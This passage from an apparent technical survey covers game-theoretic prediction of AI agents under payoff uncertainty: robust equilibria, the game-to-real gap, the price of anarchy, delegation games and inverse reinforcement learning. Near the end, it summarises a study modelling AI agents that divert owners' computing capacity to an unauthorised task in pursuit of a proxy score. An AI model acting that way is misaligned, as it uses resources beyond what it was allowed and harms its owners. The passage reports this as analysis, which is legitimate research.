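An analyst can predict some quantities without such assumptions. Bergemann and Morris analyse games with a very large number of agents, in which each agent's best action is a linear function of the average action it expects and its estimate of the state. The mean action in these games is the same whatever information the agents have. For example, if the estimates and expectations of the pricing agents described earlier are right on average, their mean price must equal the mean ideal price. Information affects only how much the prices vary and how closely they move together.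 An analyst could therefore predict the mean price confidently while knowing very little about how often both agents will charge too much at once.

### What the range takes for granted

A Bayes correlated equilibrium allows for any information the agents might have, but it takes the prior and the payoffs in each state as given. If x is −3 with probability q, the lowest possible probability of joint Share is (4q − 1)/3, or 0 if q is below 1/4. With q = 0.5 the minimum is the 1/3 found above, and with q = 0.4 it is 0.2. An analyst who knows only that q is between 0.4 and 0.6 should therefore report a lower bound of 0.2.

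Errors in the payoffs can be just as harmful. Suppose the analyst believes that the payoff from guarding in the good state is 1, but it is actually 2. The lower end of the range then falls from 1/3 to 1/6. If the actual payoff is 3 or more, the lower end falls to 0, and the analyst can no longer predict anything about how often the agents share. Adding more possible values of x to the model helps only if the analyst can also say how probable they are.

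Bayes correlated equilibrium also requires the agents to share the analyst's prior. Their information may be poor or sometimes misleading, as the false forecasts are, but they know how often it misleads them and allow for that. Agents that misjudge the prior can behave in ways that no such equilibrium describes. If training has convinced both agents that x is always 1, they may guard every time, and the probability of joint Share is then 0 instead of at least 1/3.

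## Agents that plan for the worst payoffs

Bayes correlated equilibrium allows for any information the agents might have, but it still requires them to know how probable each payoff is. In 2006 Michele Aghassi and Dimitris Bertsimas proposed a model that doesn't need these probabilities. In their robust games, each agent knows only that its payoffs lie in a certain set, called the uncertainty set, and chooses the strategy whose worst-case payoff over that set is highest.

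### Robust games

Suppose both agents in the Share and Guard game know that x is between 1.5 and 2.5, but not where in that range. If an agent expects the other to share with probability p, Share yields 4p on average, whatever x is. A worst-case agent values Guard at 1.5, its lowest possible payoff, so it shares when 4p is at least 1.5, which means p is at least 0.375.

An ordinary agent that knew x was 2 would need a probability of at least 0.5 that its partner will share before sharing itself. Caution makes the agent more willing to share here because only the payoff from guarding is uncertain. If the agent knew x was 2 but thought the payoff from joint Share could be anywhere from 3 to 5, it would need a probability of at least 2/3. In both cases, the agent assumes the worst about payoffs but not about what its partner will do.

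In a robust-optimisation equilibrium, each agent's strategy has the highest worst-case average payoff, given the others' strategies. Agent i's strategy πᵢ maximises

min E[u(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)],

where π₋ᵢ stands for the others' strategies and the minimum runs over all payoff functions u in agent i's uncertainty set. With x between 1.5 and 2.5, there are three such equilibria: joint Share, joint Guard, and one in which each agent shares with probability 0.375. Aghassi and Bertsimas proved that at least one exists in any game with finitely many agents and actions, provided the uncertainty sets are bounded. Nash's proof carries over because randomising between two strategies never gives a lower worst case than the average of their separate worst cases.

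A Bayesian game would need a probability distribution over x. If all values between 1.5 and 2.5 were equally likely and the agents learned nothing more, they would value Guard at 2, and their threshold for sharing would be 0.5. Widening the range to between 0.5 and 3.5 would leave that threshold unchanged but lower the worst-case threshold to 0.125. If the range extended below 0, worst-case agents would always share, even if x was almost always 2. The robust game needs no distribution, but its prediction can depend entirely on the most extreme payoff in the set, which may be no easier to know than the distribution.

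If every payoff can take its lowest value regardless of the others, the analyst can set every payoff to its lowest value and solve the result as an ordinary game. Worst-case agents that know only that x is between 1.5 and 2.5 behave as if x were 1.5. Joint Share is then risk-dominant, although joint Guard would be risk-dominant for ordinary agents that knew x was 2.5.

The agents may also plan for payoffs that cannot both be correct. In matching pennies, suppose the column agent loses some stake between 1 and 2 to the row agent when both choose heads. The row agent plans to win 1, while the column agent plans to lose 2. In equilibrium, the row agent plays heads with probability 0.4 and the column agent with probability 0.5. Agents that knew the stake would both play heads with the same probability, 0.5 for a stake of 1 and 0.4 for a stake of 2, so no actual stake would make them behave like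 the cautious pair.

### Cautious agents and cautious predictions

A robust-optimisation equilibrium predicts what cautious agents will do, and an operator who treats it as a cautious prediction about ordinary agents may set a subsidy too low. Suppose the operator wants both agents to share, pays 2 to any agent that does, and knows only that x is between 1.5 and 2.5. Agents that plan for the worst case will share, because even an agent that shares alone gets 2, which is more than the 1.5 it counts on from guarding. But if the agents are ordinary and know that x is 2.5, an agent that expects its partner to guard will guard too, so joint Guard is still an equilibrium. To rule it out for every possible x, the operator must pay more than 2.5.

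A cautious analyst can predict ordinary agents' behaviour by listing all the model's 2-delta-equilibria, where delta is the largest possible payoff error. The same list covers worst-case agents. Crespi, Radi and Rocca (2017), in *Robust games*, prove for a general class of games that every robust-optimisation equilibrium is an epsilon-equilibrium of the game without uncertainty, for a suitable epsilon. Epsilon can be delta if the uncertainty set contains the model's payoffs and none that differ from them by more than delta, because an agent's worst case is then never above its payoff in the model and never more than delta below it. An analyst who reports only the robust equilibria leaves out the rest of the list, which ordinary agents might play. Crespi and colleagues find that the robust and ordinary games differ significantly in a Cournot duopoly, where two firms choose how much to produce.

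*Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents* (Zhao, Trott and colleagues, 2023) models a cautious operator, a planner that commits to a policy, such as a tax schedule, to which other agents respond. The planner has only rough estimates of their payoffs, so it chooses the policy that does best under the worst plausible response. Zhao and colleagues call this strategic robustness and distinguish it from robust game theory, in which all the players are cautious.

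The agents' plausible responses are approximate coarse correlated equilibria. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a mediator privately recommends an action to each agent, and no agent could gain by deciding in advance to ignore its recommendation. A correlated equilibrium is stricter, since no agent could gain by disobeying even after seeing its recommendation. If the agents' payoffs differ from the planner's estimates by at most delta, the 2-delta bound applies here too, so a set with a margin of 2 delta contains every response the agents could settle on. Zhao and colleagues state a margin of delta, but that is too small when the estimates for two actions err in opposite directions.

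Finding the worst response in the set is NP-hard in general, so no known fast algorithm solves every case. Zhao and colleagues prove that a fast approximation exists for smooth games, in which selfish behaviour can harm the group only to a limited extent. In linear congestion games, where delays grow in proportion to traffic, their algorithm can find a response that does at least 40% of the greatest possible harm to the planner, up to a small error.

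In one experiment, a planner played a repeated game with three other agents. A planner trained against ordinary learning agents scored an average of 104 against agents of that kind and −232 against agents that also wanted to harm it. A planner trained against worst responses with a generous margin scored 221 against the ordinary agents and −53 against the harmful ones. These averages are noisy and come from the best 10 of 20 training runs for each method, chosen by a separate validation test.

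The second experiment set taxes in a simulated economy and measured welfare as productivity multiplied by equality. When taxpayers were slightly more risk-averse than in training, a tax policy learned in the ordinary way achieved 123, below the 162 achieved with no taxes. The policy trained against worst responses achieved 164, and an older tax formula named after the economist Emmanuel Saez achieved 189. Preparing for payoff errors therefore helped the learned policy, but the simpler Saez formula still did better with these taxpayers.

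### Worst cases over many steps

Many AI agents act repeatedly in an environment that changes in response. A Markov game describes this as a series of steps. At each step, the agents choose actions simultaneously. Their rewards and the probabilities of the next state depend on the current state and the joint action. An agent's payoff is the sum of its rewards, and its policy specifies how it acts in each state at each step.

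In a robust Markov game, the rewards, the transition probabilities or both may lie anywhere in an uncertainty set. An agent's robust value is its lowest expected total reward across the models in the set, given everyone's policies. In *Roping in Uncertainty*, McMahan, Artiglio and Xie (2024) define a robust Nash equilibrium as a choice of policies in which no agent can raise its robust value, from any state at any step, by changing only its own policy. A robust coarse correlated equilibrium relaxes this by adding a mediator and requiring only that no agent can raise its robust value by deciding in advance to ignore the mediator's recommendations.

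Suppose two agents share in every round, for 4 each, and after each round their contract is renewed with probability 0.9 according to the model, but possibly only 0.7. Over at most two rounds, the model gives each agent 4 + 0.9 × 4 = 7.6, and the worst case is 4 + 0.7 × 4 = 6.8. For longer games, an agent can start with the last step and work backwards, taking the worst case at each step separately:

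V(s, h) = E[r(s, a) + min Σ q(s′) · V(s′, h + 1)].

Here V(s, h) is the robust value in state s at step h, and r(s, a) is the reward for joint action a. The expectation is over the agents' choice of a, the sum is over possible next states s′, and the minimum is over the transition distributions q that the uncertainty set permits after a.

This calculation works if the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that the error for one state and joint action can take any permitted value regardless of the errors elsewhere. If the agents knew that only one of ten renewals was unreliable, they would have to compare the possible faults over the whole policy instead of treating each step separately. Rectangular sets make the problem feasible but add pessimism. The probability that all ten renewals succeed is about 35% in the model. It falls to 27% if one renewal has a success probability of 0.7, and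 to 3% if all of them do.

A weaker form, called s-rectangularity, separates the errors by state but lets the errors for different actions in the same state depend on each other. This can give an agent reason to randomise. Suppose x = 2 and the partner shares half the time, so Share and Guard both yield 2 in the model. For each partner action, let the errors in the payoffs from Share and Guard be any two numbers whose squares add up to at most 0.25. An agent that always takes the same action could lose up to 0.5. An agent that chooses by tossing a coin loses at most about 0.35, because the two errors cannot both be −0.5. The coin toss is therefore strictly better than either action, which is impossible in an ordinary game. If the errors were independent and each could be as large as 0.5, randomising would give no protection.

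### Uncertain rewards and regularised games

When only the rewards are uncertain, an agent's worst-case payoff equals its average payoff in the model minus a penalty. The penalty is the largest average loss that the uncertainty set permits for the strategies in use. In the coin-toss example, an agent that shares with probability s has a penalty of 0.5 × √(s² + (1 − s)²), which is smallest when s is one half. McMahan and colleagues prove that the robust Nash equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the ordinary game with these penalties subtracted from the payoffs. This holds for both single-step and Markov games, as long as the uncertainty is s-rectangular.

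Computer scientists call a game with such penalties a regularised game. They often penalise predictable behaviour when they train agents, because this can speed up learning. One popular method rewards entropy, a measure of how random an agent's choices are. McMahan and colleagues show that equilibria under many of these penalties are also robust equilibria for some uncertainty set. Agents may therefore behave as if they were cautious, even though nobody designed them to be. With an entropy bonus, however, the uncertainty set depends on the agents' own policies, so it is hard to interpret as doubt about a fixed objective. The result also does not establish whether training reaches these equilibria.

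Reward uncertainty removes the main computational advantage of two-agent zero-sum games, which analysts can normally solve quickly by linear programming. For example, a model might assign both agents a payoff of 0 for every outcome, while each agent fears that it might lose up to 4 by sharing alone and up to 3 by guarding, but is sure to lose nothing if both share. Their worst-case payoffs are then those of the Share and Guard game with x = 1, with 4 subtracted from each. McMahan and colleagues use the same idea to represent any two-agent game as a zero-sum game with uncertain rewards. Finding a robust equilibrium is therefore at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary two-agent game, for which nobody knows a fast algorithm.

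The difficulty arises when the penalty depends on how the agents' strategies combine. If the penalty splits into one part for each agent's own strategy, and those parts are suitably curved and easy to compute, the penalised game stays zero-sum and can be solved quickly. McMahan and colleagues list several common uncertainty sets with this property. They also extend the link to uncertain transitions, where the penalty depends on both current strategies and future values. With uncertain transitions, even zero-sum games with known rewards and only two steps can be hard to solve.

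### Learning robust equilibria from samples

Analysts often have a simulator rather than a table of transition probabilities. Three papers from 2026 give guarantees for learning equilibria from simulator samples, but they allow for errors only in the transitions, so they don't cover an agent that is unsure of its own rewards.

*Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yue Wang, 2026) gives an algorithm that learns an approximate robust coarse correlated equilibrium for any number of agents. It requires known rewards and a simulator that the learner can query at any state and joint action. Each agent guards against any shift of up to a fixed share of the transition probability. Earlier guarantees for this model required a number of samples that grew with the number of joint actions, which is nearly 10 million for ten agents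 with five actions each. Wang's bound depends only on the largest number of actions any one agent has, which is five in this example.

In exchange, the bound grows faster with the length of the game and the accuracy required. Suppose a game has ten steps with rewards between 0 and 1, each agent guards against shifts of 20%, and the total error must be below 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller than the old one only when there are at least ten agents.

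The algorithm needs extra samples because it plans for the worst case. Suppose an agent's next state is worth 1 if its partner shares and 0 if it guards, the partner chooses by tossing a coin, and errors can shift half of the transition probability. If the worst case is applied separately to each joint action, the agent's value is 0.5 when the partner shares and 0 when it guards, which averages 0.25. If the worst case is applied to the average over the coin toss, the value is 0. Because the two results differ, a single sampled transition cannot give an unbiased estimate of the worst case, and the algorithm has to draw a batch of transitions for each joint action it tries.

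*Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) applies the worst case to the average. Gai and Shi argue that this is closer to how people treat uncertainty about others. Such agents would value the coin-toss situation at 0, so the two papers' robust coarse correlated equilibria can predict different behaviour even if the model and the permitted shift are the same. Gai and Shi's guarantees extend to very large or infinite state spaces, provided a limited number of known features describes how each agent's own action affects its rewards and the transitions, once averaged over the others' actions. One guarantee requires a simulator that the learner can query freely. The other applies to agents that learn by acting, but they must act in environments chosen from the uncertainty set to approximate the worst case, not only in the nominal one.

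*Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) uses "robust Nash equilibrium" differently, for a strategy profile that is an equilibrium for ordinary agents under every transition model in the set. This makes it a cautious prediction. The same test applied to payoffs is stricter than the one for worst-case agents. If x is between 3 and 5, joint Share is an equilibrium for worst-case agents, because 4 is more than the lowest possible x, but it fails for ordinary agents when x is above 4. Some games have no equilibrium that passes the test, such as matching pennies with a stake between 1 and 2, where each stake requires different probabilities.

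An algorithm by He and Parker narrows the uncertainty set as it collects data from a two-agent game. With high probability, it returns either an approximate equilibrium of the true game or a correct certificate that no exact equilibrium exists in which the agents' choices depend only on the current state. If it returns an approximate equilibrium, such an exact equilibrium may or may not exist. If one does, the approximate equilibrium's total payoff is close to that of the best exact one. The method assumes known rewards, knowledge of which transitions are possible, and a minimum probability of reaching every relevant situation. It also requires a single learner to control both agents while it explores, which a developer can arrange in a simulator but an outside observer cannot.

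An analyst can sometimes turn uncertain rewards into uncertain transitions. For instance, guarding could lead to a state worth 4 with a probability between 0.375 and 0.625, and otherwise to a state worth 0, so its average payoff is between 1.5 and 2.5. But in Wang's model, each agent plans for probability shifts of the same size after every joint action. A shift of 0.125 would therefore also reduce the worst-case payoff for joint Share from 4 to 3.5, and a cautious agent would share only if the other agent's probability of sharing were at least about 0.43, instead of 0.375.

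## Predicting payoffs and welfare instead of actions

An analyst who can't tell which actions the agents will choose may still be able to predict how well the agents, or the people they act for, will do. In two-agent zero-sum games, small errors in the estimated payoffs can reverse the predicted actions but hardly change the predicted payoffs. Most encounters between AI agents are not zero-sum, so the analyst needs some other property of the game that limits the effect of these errors on the predicted payoffs, and only some games have one.

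### The game-to-real gap

Ferguson and colleagues define the game-to-real gap as the difference between the cost (negative payoff) an agent incurs and the cost its own model predicted. A gap can arise when agents have different models, because each may then play its part of a different solution.

They study quadratic network games, in which each agent i chooses a number uᵢ, such as how much to produce, and has the cost

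½uᵢ² − uᵢ(Σ Pᵢⱼuⱼ + εᵢ).

Here Pᵢⱼ is the strength of agent j's influence on agent i, and εᵢ is an outside influence, called a shock, such as the demand for agent i's product. The best response is to set uᵢ equal to the expression in brackets. If the links are not too strong, the only Nash equilibrium is

u = (I − P)⁻¹ε,

where I is the identity matrix. Each agent's payoff in equilibrium is half the square of its action.

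Suppose agents A and B influence each other with weight 0.9 and both have a shock of 1. In equilibrium, each agent's action equals 0.9 times the other's, plus 1, so both choose 10 and get a payoff of 50. Now suppose both must choose before they observe the shock. A forecasts it correctly and expects B to do the same, but B's forecast may be wrong.

| B's forecast | B's action | A's payoff (A expects 50) | Payoff B expects | B's payoff |
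|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 | 32 | 32 | 48 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 41 | 40.5 | 49.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 59 | 60.5 | 49.5 |

If B's forecast is 10% too low, A loses 18% of its expected payoff, while B gets only 1% less than in equilibrium. A's loss is its own action times the weight of the link times the shortfall in B's action, or 10 × 0.9 × 1 = 9, out of an expected payoff of 50. With a weight of 0.5, both actions would be only twice the shock, and the same mistake by B would reduce A's payoff by 10%, from 2 to 1.8.

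Ferguson and colleagues prove that even tiny disagreements about the shocks can give every agent an arbitrarily large gap. Their example has three agents in a ring, each of which forecasts a slightly lower shock for itself than the others forecast for it. If each agent forecasts a shock of 0.9 for itself and 1 for each of the others, the gap is about 0.6 when the links have weight 0.9, 6.4 at 0.99 and 64 at 0.999.

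These gaps are less serious than their size suggests, because the expected payoff grows even faster, from about 46 to about 467,000. But a gap can also be large relative to the expected payoff. Suppose A has a shock of 1 and thinks B has a shock of −1, when B's shock is −1.1. B knows both shocks and assumes A does too. With a link of weight 0.9, A expects a payoff of 0.14 and gets −0.11. With a weight of 0.99, A expects 0.13 and gets −2.37. A expects little activity because opposite shocks largely cancel out in this network, but its small error about B does not cancel out.

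A second proposition makes the same claim about disagreements over the strength of the links. The example in its proof supports the claim for only one of three agents. With shocks of size 1 and a disagreement of 0.1 about each link, that agent expects 50 and gets 32, while the other two get exactly what they expected.

An analyst who knows the network can still bound the gap when agents disagree only about the shocks. Ferguson and colleagues derive a bound proportional to the disagreement and inversely proportional to the square of the smallest singular value of I − P. This value measures how strongly the network damps the activity pattern it damps least. For the two agents, it equals one minus the weight of the link, so it is 0.1 at a weight of 0.9 and 0.5 at a weight of 0.5. Networks where it is close to zero are the most sensitive. In simulations of random networks with stronger damping,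 larger disagreements widened the range of gaps in both directions, so some agents did better than they had forecast.

An agent may benefit more from learning about a less connected agent than about the best-connected one. Economists often measure how well connected an agent is with Bonacich centrality, which counts its direct and indirect links to the rest of the network. In a ten-agent example from Ferguson and colleagues, agent 5 has the highest centrality, at 5, and agent 3 has 3.75. But agent 4's cost exceeds its forecast by 3.78 if it overestimates agent 3's shock by 1, and by 3.11 if it makes the same mistake about agent 5. The excess depends on how much the misjudged shock would change the actions of agent 4's own neighbours, which a centrality score for the whole network doesn't measure.

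### The price of anarchy

In some games, an analyst can bound total cost without knowing which equilibrium the agents will reach. The price of anarchy is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost the agents could achieve together. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, identified a condition that limits this ratio and continues to limit it when agents make mistakes. A game is smooth if there are numbers λ and μ, with μ below 1, such that for any two outcomes s and s*,

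Σ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s).

C is total cost and Cᵢ is agent i's cost. On the left, each agent in turn switches alone from its action in s to its action in s*, and the sum adds up the costs of the switchers. The condition therefore limits how much the other agents' behaviour can harm an agent that tries to do its part in a good outcome. The bound takes three steps:

1. Let s be an equilibrium and s* the best outcome. No agent would reduce its cost by switching alone to its part in s*.
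2. The total cost C(s) is therefore no more than the sum on the left, and so no more than λC(s*) + μC(s).
3. Rearranging gives C(s) ≤ C(s*) × λ/(1 − μ).

In a congestion game, each agent chooses a set of resources, such as roads or servers, and the cost of a resource depends on how many agents use it. Suppose the cost to each user is linear, an + b for n users, with a and b not negative. If y agents use a resource in s* and z agents use it in s, an agent that switches to it alone shares it with at most z others. The resource then adds at most ay(z + 1) + by to the sum on the left. For all whole numbers y and z from 0 upwards,

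y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z².

The resource's total cost is ay² + by in s* and az² + bz in s, so the game is smooth with λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3. The price of anarchy is therefore at most λ/(1 − μ) = 2.5.

The outcome can be this bad. Suppose three agents, arranged in a circle, each own a main server and a side server, and each server delays a job by one second for every job on it. An agent can run its job on its own two servers, or on the other agents' two main servers and the next agent's side server. If all use their own servers, each job is delayed by 2 seconds. If all use the other option, each main server has two jobs and each side server has one, so each job is delayed by 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 seconds. An agent that switched back alone would be the third user of its main server and the second of its side server, so its delay would still be 5 seconds. No agent gains by switching alone, so this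 is an equilibrium, with 2.5 times the lowest possible total delay.

The proof uses the equilibrium only in step 1, so the bound also applies to correlated and coarse correlated equilibria, and to the average cost of many learning agents that have not reached an equilibrium. Agents that only roughly minimise their costs don't harm the result much either. Suppose each agent's cost may be up to 10% above that of its best response. The sum on the left in step 2 then gains a factor of 1.1, and the bound becomes

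(1.1 × 5/3)/(1 − 1.1/3) ≈ 2.9.

An agent that acts on a mistaken objective can meet this condition too. By the same argument as the 2-delta bound, an agent misses its best response by at most 10% if its estimate of each option's cost is off by a factor of at most about 1.049. The bound worsens faster as errors grow, reaching 5 if agents may miss their best response by 50% and 10 if they may miss it by 100%.

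Roughgarden gives similar guarantees for games where agents maximise payoffs. One example is a set of simultaneous auctions for several goods, where the highest bidder for each good pays the second-highest bid. Suppose that an extra good is never worth more to a bidder because it already has others, and that no bidder bids more in total for any set of goods than the set is worth to it. Then every equilibrium achieves at least half the best possible welfare. If each bidder's payoff may be up to 10% below what its best response would earn, the guarantee drops only to about 47%.

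Other games have no useful guarantee. In the Share and Guard game, joint Guard gives the agents x/4 of what they would get from joint Share. This is 75% at x = 3 but 2.5% at x = 0.1, so an analyst who knows only that x is positive cannot guarantee any fixed share of the best welfare. The guarantee fails because an agent that does its part in the good outcome gets nothing if it shares alone. In Roughgarden's example, agents build links to form a network, and each incurs an infinite cost if the network is disconnected. A mixture of two good networks can be disconnected, so the game is not smooth, although other proofs limit the cost of its Nash equilibria. A ratio also makes no sense if total cost can be zero or negative, as it can in the quadratic network games.

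These guarantees also cover only totals, so a single agent's cost could be far more than 2.5 times what it would be in the best outcome, provided others do better.

### Drivers who misjudge the traffic

Meir and Parkes (2014), in *Playing the Wrong Game*, study agents whose mistakes about their costs may be much larger. They use the mistaken costs to predict the equilibrium the agents will reach. Their biased price of anarchy is the true total cost of that equilibrium divided by the lowest possible true total cost. They apply it to road networks with so many drivers that no single driver noticeably affects traffic.

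Suppose one road always takes an hour, and the travel time on another, in hours, equals the share of drivers who use it. Drivers who judge the traffic correctly all take the second road, because it never takes longer than the first, so they all spend an hour driving. If half took each road, the average would be 45 minutes, the lowest possible. In any network where travel times are linear in traffic, the average when drivers judge the traffic correctly is at most 4/3 of the lowest possible average.

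Pessimistic drivers who plan for twice the actual traffic would split equally between the roads, which gives the lowest average travel time. Meir and Parkes show that this level of pessimism minimizes total travel time in every network where the travel time on each road is a linear function of its traffic, because it has the same effect as an ideal toll.

Greater pessimism can make the outcome much worse. Suppose the second road takes only six minutes even when everyone uses it, but drivers plan for 20 times the actual traffic. Half of them still take the one-hour road, so the average travel time is 31.5 minutes, or 5.25 times the six-minute minimum. This ratio can grow without limit if the second road is faster and drivers are more pessimistic. When drivers' errors are small, the 4/3 bound rises gradually with the size of the error. For example, if they misjudge travel times by a factor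 of at most 1.05, the bound is about 1.47.

Meir and Parkes also bound what one kind of driver can lose when nothing is known about the others' objectives. In a network built only by joining roads end to end or side by side, drivers of one kind never do worse, by their own measure, than they would if all drivers were of their kind. The proof is short for parallel roads. If every road they would use when all drivers were of their kind became worse for them, each would have to carry more traffic than before, which is impossible because the total number of drivers is the same.

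The guarantee is weaker in more tangled networks. When a road connects the middles of two parallel routes, for instance, a driver can use parts of both routes and add to the traffic on both. The guarantee then compares the drivers' cost with what it would be if all drivers were of their kind and there were twice as many drivers.

### Delegation games

In a delegation game, machines (the agents) act for people (the principals), and the agents and principals have separate sets of payoffs. Sourbut and colleagues distinguish control failures, in which an agent does not act on its principal's preferences, from cooperation failures, in which the agents reach a poor joint outcome. A cooperation failure can happen even if each agent acts exactly as its principal would want. Either kind of failure may come from the agents' objectives or from their lack of competence.

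In the example of two self-driving cars, both take the autobahn. The next table, from Sourbut and colleagues, shows the passengers' payoffs, with the first car's passenger listed first.

| | Second car takes the autobahn | Second car takes the beachfront road |
|---|---|---|
| **First car takes the autobahn** | 2, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **First car takes the beachfront road** | 4, 6 | 3, 0 |

With both cars on the autobahn, the passengers get 2 and 3, an average of 2.5. The best outcome for them has the first car on the beachfront road and the second on the autobahn, which gives them 4 and 6, an average of 5. The first car would take the beachfront road if it had its passenger's payoffs, and this would produce the best outcome. Better cooperation between the cars might not. The cars' total payoff is highest when they take different roads, but it is the same whichever car takes the beachfront road,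 and if the second car takes it, each passenger gets only 3.

Sourbut and colleagues measure alignment on a scale from 0 for opposite preferences to 1 for identical ones, after removing differences of shift and scale from the payoffs. In the version they use in their experiments, the first car's alignment with its passenger is about 0.24 and the second's is about 0.90. Individual capability measures how close an agent comes to its best response, and both cars score 1. Their collective capability is 0 because they do no better together than in their worst equilibrium.

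Their main theorem bounds the principals' average loss compared with the best outcome:

loss ≤ (4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r[(w₀ − wε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R.

The first term covers misalignment. IAᵢ is agent i's alignment, m̂ᵢ is the size of its principal's stakes, n is the number of agents, and K is a constant that depends on how one measures alignment (1 in this example). The terms in square brackets use the agents' average payoff, which is w* at best, w₀ in the worst Nash equilibrium and wε in the worst outcome consistent with the agents' individual mistakes. CC is their collective capability. The factor r converts the agents' payoffs to the principals' scale, and R corrects for agents whose payoffs convert at different rates. R can be zero if the rates are equal or all the agents have the same preferences.

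In the two-car example, the bound is about 4.3, while the passengers actually lose 2.5. The passengers' best and worst outcomes differ by only 3.5, so the bound rules out nothing. If the first car had its passenger's payoffs, the bound would fall to about 0.85 and the actual loss to zero. The theorem is therefore more informative about agents whose payoffs already match their principals' fairly well.

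Good control does not guarantee high welfare. Sourbut and colleagues show that even when every agent shares its principal's preferences and responds perfectly to the others, the only equilibrium can have almost the lowest possible welfare. This can happen even when the agents' preferences are almost identical to one another, as in the game where two agents undercut each other on quality. For any level of individual error, however small, there is also a game in which every exact equilibrium gives all agents their ideal payoff, but agents that make errors of that size could end up close to the worst outcome.

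Even perfect alignment and capability guarantee only that no principal could do better without another doing worse. The agents then maximise the sum of their own payoffs, so an agent with payoffs on a larger scale counts for more. Rescaling an agent's payoffs doesn't change behaviour when each agent pursues its own payoff, but it can determine which principal benefits when the agents cooperate.

A second bound limits how far the best achievable welfare can fall short of the ideal, in which everyone gets their favourite outcome at once. The shortfall is at most proportional to one minus the players' collective alignment, which measures how similar their preferences are. For the cars, the ideal average is 6 and the best achievable is 4, since only one car can have the autobahn to itself.

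In experiments on random games with about ten outcomes, the principals' welfare rose with each of the four measures, and alignment mattered more than capability. The bounds were looser in larger games. Sourbut and colleagues found alignment much easier to estimate than capability from a sample of outcomes and payoffs, because an analyst who sees only what the agents achieved may not know what they could have achieved.

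### Separate payoffs for behaviour and welfare

Tang and Xu (2025), in *AI Plays?*, propose using two sets of payoffs even when an agent has no separate principal. The payoffs the agent acts on predict its behaviour, and its true payoffs measure its welfare. They take up a distinction by John Harsanyi between people's actual preferences, which error or strong emotion may distort, and the preferences they would have under ideal conditions. In their model, an agent acts on

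p = δU + (1 − δ)D,

where U is its true payoff, D is a distortion and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the true payoff. Once the analyst knows p, the game has equilibria like any other, but the analyst evaluates them with U.

For example, two agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which each has a true payoff of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each agent also feels guilt when it defects, which counts as −1 in D. If δ is below one half, each agent prefers to cooperate whatever the other does, so both cooperate and get a true payoff of 3. Without the distortion, both would defect and get 1.

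A distortion can also benefit one agent at another's expense. In Tang and Xu's version of chicken, two drivers head towards each other. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 2 and the other gets −2. If both go straight, each gets −4, and if both swerve, each gets 1. Suppose the second driver is angry, so that their D adds 2 for going straight, and their δ is below one half. The second driver then prefers to go straight whatever the first does, so the first swerves. In true payoffs, the angry driver gets 2 and the calm one gets −2.

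Tang and Xu assume that the agents know one another's distortions. If the calm driver did not know that the other was angry, it might go straight too, and both would get −4. An analyst also needs separate evidence about U, because behaviour depends only on p.

The agents' actions can also make the two sets of payoffs diverge. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models AI agents that divert computing capacity from their owners' work to an unauthorised task. As total diversion rises, so does the probability of a common loss that destroys part of the economy's production. This loss reduces the owners' income but has less effect on the proxy score that the agents also pursue. As the loss becomes more likely, useful work therefore becomes less rewarding relative to the score, and the agents divert more. Investors take the probability of the loss as given, although their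 combined choices help determine it. An analyst who assumed that the score would fall in proportion to income would miss this feedback and underestimate both the diversion and the risk.

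## Inferring objectives from behaviour and predicting under new rules

An analyst often has a log of an agent's behaviour but no estimate of its payoffs. Inverse reinforcement learning uses such a log to infer a reward function that would explain the behaviour. With one agent, the analyst looks for a reward function that makes the observed behaviour optimal. With several, each agent's best policy depends on the others' policies, so the analyst usually assumes that the observed policies form an equilibrium and looks for reward functions, one per agent, that would make them an equilibrium. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) studies the set of all such reward functions, called the feasible set.

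### What equilibrium play reveals

The feasible set is always large. An agent that gets the same payoff from every outcome never gains by changing its behaviour, so constant payoffs fit any behaviour. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of payoffs that are all zero.

Ruling out constant payoffs doesn't help much. If two agents always share, the analyst can infer that each does at least as well by sharing as by guarding when its partner shares, but not what it would gain or lose with a partner that guards. Even if the analyst knows that the game is Share and Guard, with its payoffs of 4 and 0, any x up to 4 fits the log. Depending on x, joint Share may or may not be risk-dominant, and if x is negative, joint Guard isn't an equilibrium.

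Freihaut and Ramponi make the same point with the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose Stag or Hare and do best to match. If the analyst has seen only joint Stag, one feasible reward function makes Stag best whatever the other hunter does, which removes the joint Hare equilibrium. Another feasible function adds equilibria in which the hunters choose differently. A single agent's rewards are ambiguous too, but all its optimal policies give it the same reward, while different equilibria of one game can give the players very different rewards. Freihaut and Ramponi consider requiring the reward function to fit every equilibrium of the original game, but an analyst would rarely know them all.

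Even estimating the feasible set can be impossible. If an agent never guards, the analyst infers that Guard is no better than Share. If it guards once in a million runs as part of an exact equilibrium, Guard must be exactly as good as Share. A log of ordinary length can't distinguish these cases, although their feasible sets are very different. Barbara and colleagues prove that no fixed number of observations is enough for every exact equilibrium, unless each action an agent uses has some minimum probability. With a minimum of 1%, it takes about 300 observations to be 95% sure of seeing a particular action at least once. The analyst can instead assume only an epsilon-equilibrium, but the number of observations needed then grows in proportion to 1/epsilon.

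### Wrong assumptions about rationality

Many methods assume that agents choose better actions more often, but not always. In a quantal response equilibrium, the probability of each action is proportional to the exponential of its average payoff divided by τ, the temperature, which measures how noisy the agent's choices are. In the Share and Guard game, if the other agent shares with probability q, an agent shares with the probability p that satisfies

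ln(p/(1 − p)) = (4q − x)/τ.

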